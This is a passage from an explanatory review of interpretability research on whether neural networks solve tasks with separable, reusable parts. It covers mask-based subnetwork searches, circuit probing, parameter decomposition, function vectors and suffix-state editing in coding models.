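The visual rules combined three properties: whether one shape is inside another, whether shapes touch, and how many shapes there are. Lepori and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and repeated the experiments with different random seeds, which set the random choices in a run, such as a network's starting weights. They also tried a vision transformer but excluded it because it didn't learn the rules well enough to be worth searching for parts. The positive results for images therefore come only from convolutional networks.

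Many of these networks fitted both predictions. For Number-Contact, the separation was much clearer for one of the two subroutines than for the other. A network can therefore be structurally compositional to a degree. It may have a fairly self-contained mechanism for one part of a rule but handle the other part with weights that serve both.

For language, they used BERT-Small, a four-layer version of the language model BERT, and odd-one-out puzzles made of sentences. One rule concerned subject-verb agreement. The subject is singular in both "The key to the cabinets is rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty", but the verb is singular only in the first. One subroutine checks whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other checks the verb. The second rule concerned reflexive pronouns, as in "The farmer near the guards hurt himself", where the pronoun has to agree with "farmer",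 not the nearer "guards". The search again often found subnetworks that fitted the predictions.

BERT-Small separated the subroutines more reliably when it started from pretrained weights than from random ones, but pretraining brought no comparable benefit for images. One plausible explanation is that predicting words constantly depends on whether a noun or verb is singular, so a pretrained language model may already have a separate mechanism for it. General training on images probably depends less on whether one outline encloses another. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, though, and the language and image networks also differed in design.

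According to a note in the paper, the trained networks were above 99 percent accurate, but the appendix lists one Inside-Contact network at 75.9 percent and two pretrained BERT-Small runs near 65 percent. A network that hasn't learned a rule may not have learned the rule's subtasks either, so these three runs are weak evidence for or against separate parts.

Lepori and colleagues also chose the settings of the mask search to maximize the ablation score, the same measure they used to test the second prediction. This is defensible for the question of whether separable subnetworks exist at all, because a badly tuned search could miss them. But some settings will score well by luck, so choosing the best one probably inflates the sizes of the differences somewhat.

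### Could the search have created the parts itself?

Training a mask can produce abilities that a network didn't have. Csordás and colleagues discuss a 2019 study in which networks with random, frozen weights performed well above chance once researchers trained a mask for them. Among millions of random weights, some subset will do something useful. Mask training might therefore have created the inside subnetwork, even though the training changes no weights.

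Lepori and colleagues checked this by running the same search on networks with random weights. Most results from trained networks differed from this control, but three did not. For those three, the masks provide no evidence that training created separate parts.

The control probably matters more for the first prediction than for the second. A mask might find an inside detector among random weights, but deleting it would leave only other random weights, which should be no better at contact puzzles than at inside puzzles. A clearly negative difference after ablation is therefore harder to get by accident. This difference is the most informative measure, but it also guided the choice of settings, so it is the most exposed to selection.

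The paper also reports significance tests, comparing the differences with chance variation between runs. A significant result is evidence that a difference would recur if someone trained the same kind of network on the same rule again. We can't infer from it how often structural compositionality would occur across other rules or designs, because the study covers only a handful of each.

Another check concerns overlap. Lepori and colleagues searched for each subroutine's mask separately, so nothing prevented two masks from keeping the same weights, and they measured how much the masks shared. A usual measure is intersection over union, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Some overlap is inevitable. If two unrelated masks each keep a random fraction $p$ of the weights, their expected score is about

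$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is one third when each keeps half. Overlap also makes the ablation test harder to pass. Deleting the inside subnetwork then deletes some of the weights that contact puzzles need, which lowers accuracy on both. Separable parts in this sense don't have to be completely disjoint, only distinct enough for the network to lose one and keep most of the other.

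### The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues

Csordás and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar method. They distinguished two properties that a network built from reusable parts ought to have. It should *specialize*, using different weights for different functions, and *reuse* the same weights whenever the same function comes up. The networks they tested generally specialized but didn't reuse weights.

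In a separate study, researchers tested specialization by training networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified which operation to perform. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in the middle, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a simple feedforward network and set the extra input to multiplication, the network tended to add instead. This fits well with Lepori and colleagues' findings.

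To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each. The two sums are the same operation on the same range of numbers, so one adder could serve for both. They then deleted the weights that the network needed for $a+b$. In a feedforward network, accuracy on $a+b$ fell from 100 percent to 20 percent, while accuracy on $c+d$ stayed at 94 percent. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps and could have used one adder twice, accuracy was 2 percent on $a+b$ and 100 percent on $c+d$. The networks had learned addition separately for each sum.

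Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to sharing an adder. A network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format and send each answer to the right place. An ordinary network can do this only with its weights, which transform information as they move it, so learning addition a second time may be easier than learning to route the numbers.

Csordás and colleagues also tested networks on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained networks on the full range of commands and then trained a mask on a restricted set that included "jump" only on its own. If the network applied one general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept the weights for that rule, because commands such as "walk twice" need them too. Instead, the masked networks did much worse on combinations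 with "jump", and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. They conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations. They found the same pattern with a transformer, and with mathematics problems that they divided into easy and hard.

Differences between the two search methods probably don't explain the disagreement. Csordás and colleagues ran their search twice on the same network for pairs of image classes, and the two masks had an intersection over union of about 93 percent, so randomness in the search had little effect. They also masked only half of a network's layers at a time. The masked and unmasked layers still worked together in nearly every case, which suggests that the masks didn't change what the weights do.

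Lepori and colleagues reply that they asked a different question. They tested whether a network solves the two parts of a single rule with separable weights, which doesn't require reuse. Csordás and colleagues accept this distinction in a note that says a compositional solution may fail to reuse a module. The double-addition network has a separate removable subnetwork for each sum, so it would pass a test for separate parts even though it learned the same skill twice. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the two papers as mixed evidence on modularity, but their results are mostly compatible.

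This reply successfully defends structural compositionality, but it also narrows what the finding supports. In the additive decomposition, approximate composition means that the vector for "blue" is the same for circles and squares. The equivalent for weights would be one inside detector that works in many tasks. A network trained only on Inside-Contact has no second task in which to use its detector, so Lepori and colleagues' design can show separation but not recombination.

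### Later tests of reuse

The closest follow-ups change the task or the method instead of repeating the original experiment. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained one transformer with about 58 million weights to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing a string. They used continuous sparsification with Lepori and colleagues' temperature schedule, but they masked neurons' outputs instead of weights and replaced each excluded neuron's output with its average instead of zero. They also tested the method on transformers they had built by hand, where they knew which neurons mattered, and it found all of those neurons.

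They called the surviving neurons for each operation its circuit. Circuits overlapped more for some similar operations. Those for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had intersection-over-union scores of 0.36 to 0.42. Most other pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. This low overlap is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because the largest circuit kept 39 percent of the neurons, and two random masks of that size would score about 0.24 by the formula above.

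Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. The "echo" operation copies a string and adds its last symbol again, so A B C becomes A B C C. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the circuit for reversing one could do this, but the merged circuit was right 78 percent of the time. This looks like recombination, because starting to repeat the string and then starting to reverse it would give the right answer. But the full network could already echo strings, and a merged circuit keeps more of that network than either circuit alone, so some of the gain may have come from restoring neurons that echo needed anyway.

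The other merged circuits were less successful. Combining the circuits for swapping and reversing gave only 33 percent accuracy on moving the first symbol to the end. Merging also made circuits worse at their original tasks. The reversal circuit had reversed up to 96 percent of strings correctly, but this fell to 45 percent when it was merged with the swap circuit. Parts that could be freely recombined would interfere with each other much less.

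Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, come closer to a direct test of reuse. They trained small networks to compute five functions of two binary inputs: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. They identified the weights that mattered most for each function by removing weights one at a time. They then used the addition weights to compute $a+b$ and passed the result, along with $a$, to the multiplication weights. This reproduced $a(a+b)$ without further training, and in the networks with the most compact parts, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network.

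So the addition and multiplication weights could work outside the setting in which the network had learned them. However, the researchers chose which part came first, converted its output to exact zeros and ones, and passed it to the next part. Csordás and colleagues think this routing is hard for ordinary networks to learn. The experiment shows that learned parts can be reusable, but not that a network reuses them by itself.

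Shi and colleagues also found that penalizing the total size of the weights during training, in a way that pushes many of them to zero, encouraged separation. They used a score that rises as the influence of the important weights becomes more concentrated on single functions. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. Early layers remained more widely shared. How far a network separates its subtasks may therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on the tasks, which could help explain why Lepori and colleagues' results varied between settings.

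### What a subnetwork does, and what a mask can miss

A subnetwork that gives the right answers may still work in an unexpected way. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, built on Lepori and colleagues' finding and looked for a subnetwork that would handle new sentence structures. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test used them with indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole network translated 47 percent of the new sentences correctly, but a subnetwork inside it translated 91 percent. (The researchers trained the mask on other sentences with the new structure, so the search had examples of what it needed to find.)

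Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the subnetwork's activations. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the subnetwork depended on grammar. But when they erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, accuracy fell much less than expected if the subnetwork were applying the grammatical rule. They conclude that it relied partly on a non-compositional shortcut, which the network had learned early in training.

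Structural compositionality rules out a single template for the whole rule, but each of Lepori and colleagues' subnetworks could still rely on its own set of templates. A subnetwork that solves inside puzzles and fails contact puzzles is separate from whatever solves contact puzzles, but it might still detect "inside" by comparing pictures with stored examples of enclosed shapes.

Masks can also miss existing parts. A mask keeps or deletes individual weights or neurons, but a network may spread a function over many neurons that also do other things. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, examined vision models, language models and recurrent networks in which single neurons weren't specialized. They often found a clear division of labour between *subspaces*, sets of directions in the activations that each combine many neurons. In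 recurrent networks that earlier work had judged not to be modular, they could disrupt either of two tasks while sparing the other. Deleting individual neurons can't isolate a direction that combines many of them. Deleting weights is more precise, but has a similar limitation when one weight serves several functions. Some of the weaker results in Lepori and colleagues' study may therefore reflect the method rather than the networks.

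### Rules and models that remain untested

"Inside and touching" is about the simplest compositional rule there is, because a network can check each property without the result of the other check. Many problems require steps that build on each other. To compute $(a+b)\times c$, a network has to finish the addition before it can multiply, and the sum has to reach the part that multiplies in a form that part can use. Circuit probing, a later method from the same researchers, adapts mask training to look for intermediate results like this sum.

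The rules also don't require a network to keep track of which part belongs where, because "and" is symmetrical and swapping $SR_1$ and $SR_2$ changes nothing. Order does matter in a sentence like "Jerry loves Paul". A network could have excellent separate detectors for "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" and still confuse that sentence with "Paul loves Jerry".

Lepori and colleagues also knew the subroutines in advance and made a set of puzzles for each. This is a reasonable way to test a specific hypothesis, but a network might divide a task differently. It could solve Inside-Contact by measuring the distance between two outlines and then checking which side of the larger outline the smaller shape is on. A search for "inside" and "contact" might find only partial matches, even though the network has two separate parts.

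The largest gap between BERT-Small and large language models is size. BERT-Small has four layers and about 29 million weights, while large language models have billions of weights and learn many tasks instead of one rule at a time. More tasks might make reusable parts more useful, since learning the same skill separately for each task would duplicate work. More weights might make reusable parts less useful. When Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of related tasks, the network shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones.

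## Which intermediate values does a network compute, and where?

To say when a book's author was born, a person must first work out who the author is. The author is an *intermediate variable*, a value computed on the way to an answer. If networks solve such problems in parts, they should compute these values somewhere and pass them on. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced circuit probing, which searches one block of a transformer for the neurons that compute an intermediate variable the researcher has specified.

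### How circuit probing works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model computes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural before it predicts the verb. The researcher picks one attention block or MLP, collects sentence openings, and labels each subject singular or plural. The model's weights stay frozen.

The model processes each opening as usual until it reaches the chosen block. There, a mask keeps some neurons and deletes the others, and the reduced block computes the vector that it would add to the residual stream. If the remaining neurons compute the subject's number, these output vectors should fall into two groups. The search therefore looks for a mask that makes the groups as distinct as possible, using the *soft nearest neighbours loss*. For $b$ inputs with labels $y_i$ and output vectors $v_i$, it is

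$$L = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\cos(v_i,v_k)}}$$

Each fraction compares an output's similarity to others with the same label against its similarity to all the others. With two singular and two plural sentences, each fraction is 1/3 if all four outputs point the same way, since one of the other three outputs has the same label. It rises to $e/(e+2e^{-1})$, or about 0.79, if the singular outputs point one way and the plural ones point the opposite way. Minimizing the loss increases the fractions. Continuous sparsification makes the mask trainable, and an L0 penalty keeps it small, as in the search for "inside" and "touching". That search needed a puzzle for each subroutine, but this one needs only labels, so it also works for values that never appear in the model's final output.

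The neurons that remain form the circuit, which the researcher then tests in two ways. First, the researcher stores one output vector for each value of the variable and labels each new input by the nearest stored vector. With only one example per value, this classifier can hardly learn the task by itself. Second, the researcher deletes the circuit from the model and checks which behaviour gets worse.

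### Squaring first, or adding first?

Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when $a^2-b^2$ is divided by 113. Since $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$, the network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. With $a=12$ and $b=5$, the first method gives 144 − 25 and the second gives 17 × 7. Both equal 119, so the remainder is 6 either way, and only the intermediate values differ.

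In the attention block, circuit probing identified $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 99 percent accuracy, and $a+b$ and $a-b$ with 1 percent. The search returned empty circuits for the latter two. This suggests that the network squares $a$ and $b$ before combining them.

Deleting the circuit for either square cut the network's accuracy from 100 percent to below 1 percent. But each circuit contained about 53 percent of the parameters, and removing half of a block might ruin the network regardless of what that half computed. A retraining experiment is more convincing. The trained network learned to compute $a^2$ faster than a new network did but learned $a+b$ more slowly, as one would expect if it already computed the squares but not the sum.

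### One value that serves two tasks

Lepori and colleagues tested for reuse, which Csordás and colleagues had mostly failed to find. They gave a transformer three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a marker for one of two tasks. Task 1 required the remainder of $a$ after division by 29 and the remainder of $b$ after division by 31. Task 2 required the same remainder of $a$ and the remainder of $c$ after division by 23. The researchers searched separately on each task for the circuits that compute these values, then deleted the circuits.

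| Deleted circuit | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of $a$, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Remainder of $a$, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Remainder of $b$, needed only for Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Remainder of $c$, needed only for Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Deleting the circuit for the shared value ruined performance on both tasks, even when the search for that circuit had used only one of them. When the deleted circuit was for an unshared value, the task that used the value was ruined, but the other was only partly damaged. So the network seems to have computed the remainder of $a$ once and used it for both tasks.

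The separation is far from complete, since 28 and 48 percent are well below the intact network's performance. The circuits for $b$ and $c$ were mostly distinct in the weights that produce queries, keys and values, but they overlapped almost completely in the weights that produce the block's output. After inspecting the overlap, Lepori and colleagues deleted only the parts of the circuits in the query, key and value weights.

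This result is compatible with the double-addition experiment. Here, $a$ arrives at the same position in both tasks, so the network can reuse the computation without the routing that a shared adder would have needed.

As a check on the probes, the experiment also looked for a remainder of the number that each task ignored. Linear probes and circuit probing found the values each task needed but not this remainder. Nonlinear probes found the remainder too, probably because the ignored number was still readable in the activations and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to do the division itself.

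### Following a circuit through training

Some networks memorize their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, an effect called *grokking*. Lepori and colleagues produced it by training a transformer on a third of all problems of the form $a^2+b$ modulo 113. Accuracy on the other problems rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100 percent by pass 17,500.

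Circuit probing for $a^2$ improved gradually and exceeded 90 percent before pass 10,000, so the network had learned most of this computation before its answers reflected it. Linear and nonlinear probes could decode $a^2$ almost from the start, but they could also decode $b^2$ with 100 percent accuracy, although the task never requires it. If the activations identify $b$, a probe can learn to match each number to its square, which would also explain the early success with $a^2$.

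Circuit probing scored 54.9 percent on $b^2$, where chance is 50 percent because nearly every square comes from two numbers. For example, the squares of 2 and 111 both leave a remainder of 4. If a block only encodes which number it received, the stored vector for "4" will match just one of these inputs. A block that computes squares should produce similar vectors for both inputs.

Deleting the supposed circuit for $b^2$ nevertheless destroyed the network's performance, because the search had returned neurons that didn't compute $b^2$ but mattered for something else. We can therefore draw conclusions about a variable from ablation only if the circuit has first passed the classification test.

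### Singular and plural in GPT-2

Researchers can write down every possible intermediate step for arithmetic, but nobody can do this for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Lepori and colleagues applied the method to these models too. They used sentence openings such as "the authors behind the assistants", in which a second noun may distract from the subject, and searched for the subject's number at the last word. The model passed if it then scored "are" above "is" for a plural subject, or "is" above "are" for a singular one. They ran a similar test on reflexive pronouns, in which the model chose between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself".

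In GPT-2 Small, the attention block of layer 6 (counting from zero) mattered most for both. Deleting its circuit substantially reduced accuracy, including on sentences with two distracting nouns, which the mask search had not used. Deleting equally large random sets of neurons from outside the circuit did not reduce accuracy. This control, which the arithmetic experiments lacked, makes the result much stronger. The damage was also specific. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model's fifteen most likely continuations included "are" and "have". Without the circuit, those two words dropped off the list and "is" appeared, but the list was otherwise much the same.

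The circuits for verbs and for pronouns were in the same block but had little overlap. Subject number is useful for both, so one mechanism might have been enough, but GPT-2 Small seems to have learned two.

An earlier step, computing whether a noun is plural, looks more reusable. In phrases like "the farmer near the parents", Lepori and colleagues searched for neurons that compute the number of the *second* noun and found them in the first MLP. Deleting these neurons reduced verb agreement with the *first* noun nearly to chance. The same neurons apparently compute a noun's number wherever it occurs, and a later attention block selects the noun that the verb must agree with. In approximate composition, "plural" should make the same contribution in different positions, and this result is some of the better evidence that it does.

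The results were less clear in the larger model, GPT-2 Medium. The attention block of layer 7 mattered most for reflexive pronouns, but no single circuit was responsible for subject-verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, in which case deleting one would have little effect. The method searches one block at a time, so it would work poorly for any value that a model computes in several blocks.

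### What each method needs to know beforehand

Lepori and colleagues compared circuit probing with several alternatives. *Amnesic probing* erases the information a linear classifier could use to read a variable from the activations, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Distributed alignment search* looks for directions in the activations that carry a variable, swaps the activations along those directions between two inputs, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose the network is computing $12^2-5^2$ and the researcher swaps in $a^2$ from a problem where $a=20$. If the swap replaces only $a^2$, the answer should become 400 − 25 = 375, which leaves a remainder of 36.

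| Method | What the researcher must supply | Result for $b^2$ when the task is $a^2+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | The variable and its value for each input | Reads it with 100% accuracy |
| Amnesic probing | The variable and its value for each input | Erasing it lowers accuracy, as if the network used it |
| Distributed alignment search | The variable and every step from the inputs to the answer | Finds no effect |
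| Circuit probing | The variable, its value for each input and a block to search | 54.9% accuracy, close to chance |

Amnesic probing fails here because $b^2$ can be read from $b$. Erasing every linear trace of $b^2$ also erases $b$, which the network needs. In the two-task experiment, erasing any of the values left accuracy below 5 percent on both tasks, so the method couldn't show which values the tasks shared.

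Distributed alignment search gives the strongest evidence when researchers can use it, because they predict a particular new answer instead of just a failure. In the first experiment, the swaps succeeded 98 to 99 percent of the time for the two squares and 1 percent of the time for the sum and difference. However, to predict the new answer, researchers need a complete account of how the variable combines with everything else. They can give one for arithmetic and for some narrow questions about text, but not for predicting the next word in general. Circuit probing requires only a guess about one variable.

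The method can delete a value but can't replace it with another, because several circuits in a block contribute to a single output vector and Lepori and colleagues don't know how the circuits combine. They warn that a computation may be present even if the search fails to find it.

The main limit is that the researcher has to name the variable in advance. In the first experiment, the candidates were two routes derived from algebra, and the network used one of them. If it had used a third, all four searches might have failed, and the results would not have shown what to look for instead. Nobody has a list of candidate variables for most of what language models do.

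### Finding parts without naming them

In *parameter decomposition*, researchers first split a network's weights into parts and then try to work out what each part does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

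The method worked on three toy models but was impractical beyond them. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. Researchers also had to specify how many parts an input uses, which is among the things they would want to find out. To remove both obstacles, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix $W$ into much smaller pieces:

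$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece, or *subcomponent*, responds to one direction in the activations, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. A helper network estimates how important the piece is for a given input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can be scaled by any number between 0 and 1. A penalty on importance pushes the helper network to assign low importance to as many pieces as possible.

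The random strengths guard against a decomposition that only memorises the training examples. Such a decomposition could have a separate set of weights for each example, which gives the right output for that example, and switch on only the set that applies. This would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails once the supposedly unnecessary sets can be switched on too, because they interfere.

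The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then extended it to transformers and tested it on GPT-2 Small with two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". It found 96 active subcomponents. Three in the first MLP were specific to one athlete, and suppressing them made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete while barely affecting the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Because the test used only two sentences, a subcomponent that seems to represent "basketball" could represent anything that distinguishes one sentence from the other.

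### From a small language model to parts of large ones

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply such a method to a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. In addition to random strengths, they used an adversarial search for the combination of "unnecessary" pieces whose removal does the most damage. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Some have an obvious role, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of "to be". Giving the method between half and four times as many subcomponents hardly changed how many it used, which suggests that it wasn't producing ever narrower ones.

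The decomposition also found intermediate steps that nobody had named beforehand. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. An attention block in layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to the current position, which helps trigger a more specific query in layer 2 that retrieves the kind of bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant output subcomponents in layer 2, the model still predicted a closing bracket but favored the wrong kind. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

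Bushnaq and colleagues used the same example to criticize simpler masks. A search without the adversary explained the prediction with only 14 subcomponents, but that explanation failed when the adversary could partly restore or remove the others. The search with the adversary needed 158. They conclude that subnetworks found with ordinary learned masks are unlikely to faithfully reflect how a network works. Circuit probing uses masks of this kind, so its circuits may omit neurons that contribute. Such omissions would weaken a claim to have found the whole mechanism more than the claim that a block computes the subject's number.

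Their own decomposition is also only partly faithful. With just the subcomponents marked as important running, the model predicted about as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The adversary could also still change the model's output. The change was moderate after 20 steps of searching, with a divergence of 0.83 (zero means no change), but after 160 steps the divergence was 25.

In an Alignment Forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers described their method as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One reader questioned the method's reliance on parts that matter for only a few tokens, because the most important computations may be active on many tokens.

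This version has so far done poorly on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one weight matrix from each of three models. A language model judge was given four passages that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The judge was right 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 Small, but only 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion).

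Their alternative scored 68, 62 and 57 percent. It ties each part of the weights to a feature of the activations and requires the parts to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final prediction. It doesn't require that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or harmful effects. But the requirement rules out phrase-book decompositions, so without it the new parts, though easier to interpret, come with a weaker guarantee that the model uses them in the same way.

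Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small together, into 442,368 parts. They checked these parts against a mechanism that earlier researchers had mapped, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Without using any labels from that work, the method found parts that respond to repeated names. These parts feed into an attention head that steers the model away from the repeated name. When the researchers removed one pair of parts from that head, the attention pattern that produces this effect largely disappeared.

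This is a success for an unsupervised search, although the researchers already knew which heads to inspect and what those heads do. Even with that knowledge, they only partly understood several of the parts. For a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet, researchers would have to label the parts themselves by inspecting the passages that activate each one and testing what happens when they remove it.

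## Can features be taken from one context and recombined in another?

A network might compute a value in one place but be unable to use it elsewhere. To test recombination, researchers take the vector for a feature from one set of inputs, add it to the activations for a different input, and check whether the output changes as expected. The best coding models of 2026 often pass this test, even when the edit has to supply both a calculation and a programming language, but they do worse as more features are combined. The method began with arithmetic on the vectors for single words.

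### From words to tasks

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) turned analogies like king − man + woman into a test of 19,544 questions covering fourteen relations, including capital cities, plurals and superlatives. They answered each question by adding and subtracting word vectors, and counted only exact matches as correct. One of their training methods, which learns each word's vector by predicting its neighbours in text, got 55 percent of the questions about meaning and 59 percent of those about grammar. Another got 64 percent on grammar but only 24 percent on meaning. Vector arithmetic therefore moved many features from one word to another, but it often failed, and the failure rate depended on the training method.

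A word vector of this kind is the same in every sentence, so the test says little about how a network processes text. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked inside language models and worked with tasks instead of words. A model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, early:" can infer from the examples that it should give opposites, and continue with "late". Todd and colleagues searched for the attention heads that carry this information to the end of the prompt. (Heads are attention mechanisms that run side by side within a layer.) They computed each head's average output over many prompts for a task. Then they gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with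 the largest effect. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's *function vector*:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompts for task $t$.

Adding the vector to a prompt that contained only the query word raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only words that the model gets right when it has ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of the word 0.3 percent of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7 percent with it.

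A function vector seems to trigger a procedure in later layers rather than directly changing a word's vector into the answer's vector. Adding the function vector in the last layers has little effect, and no single fixed vector, added to word vectors, could turn every word into its opposite.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a task's vector has parts of its own. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to repeat the first country, repeat the last one, or name the capital of either. If position and operation make separate contributions, then

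$$v_{\text{last capital}} \approx v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

and the sum on the right should make the model answer "Paris". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on five of the eight tasks they tried.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from the task itself | Vector built from three other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
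| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Word to its opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In seven of the eight tasks, the vector built by addition did at least as well as the one extracted from the task itself. On three, it also beat a prompt with ten examples. Addition clearly failed only on translation into French. Where both vectors scored low, as with the past tense, the problem may be how researchers extract function vectors rather than how they add them. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when one vector selects an item and another transforms it, because different mechanisms may carry out the two steps.

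*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its main findings about transferable task states could be reproduced with function vectors, but that function vectors failed to trigger tasks without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Hiding the task after the model has read it

Programs allow a more demanding test because their parts vary independently and a computer can check the result. The same calculation can be written in Haskell or Java, using a loop or recursion, in which a function calls itself. In October 2026, Christensen and colleagues tested whether coding models represent a program as a sum of separate terms for the calculation, the language and the choice between a loop and recursion.

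Christensen and colleagues first needed to find a place where a model stores the whole task. Each of their prompts began with a description, such as a request for a Rust function that returns the sum of a number's digits. The same instruction about the format of the answer, the *suffix*, followed every description. A transformer stores keys and values for each token it has read, and later tokens retrieve information from them. The researchers let the model read the whole prompt and then blocked attention to the description, so the model had to write the program from what it had stored at the suffix. Padding kept the suffix at the same positions in every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' suffix states had to come from their descriptions.

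Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models on 310 problems, made up of 31 tasks in each of ten programming languages. A program passed only if it gave the right output on six test inputs. Three of the tasks followed invented rules, so models couldn't solve them from memory alone. When the description was hidden, weaker and older models generally lost much more of their ability, while the most capable coding models still solved many of the problems. The researchers call this "compiling" the task, by analogy with compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run.

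The suffix has limited room. When a request for a digit sum included extra instructions, Gemma-4-31B needed a longer suffix to keep them all. It was also less likely to store instructions that mattered little for the calculation, and tended to look those up again in the description when it could.

The editing experiments used the three models that did best in the screen: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They also included RWKV-7, a 13-billion-parameter recurrent network that carries everything it has read forward in one running state. Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code, served as a control.

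### How to install a function and Haskell together

Suppose the model has read a request for a digit sum in Rust, and the researchers want a digit product in Rust. If the additive decomposition holds, the difference between the two functions is the same in every language, so they can measure it without using Rust at all:

$$\Delta_F[\text{product}\leftarrow\text{sum}] = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\big[\bar Z(\text{product},\lambda)-\bar Z(\text{sum},\lambda)\big]$$

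Here $\Lambda$ is a set of languages other than Rust, and $\bar Z$ is the average suffix state over prompts with the same function and language. The prompts in each pair share a language, so the language's contribution cancels. If a model had a separate "digit product" feature for every language, an average from the other languages would probably not work in Rust.

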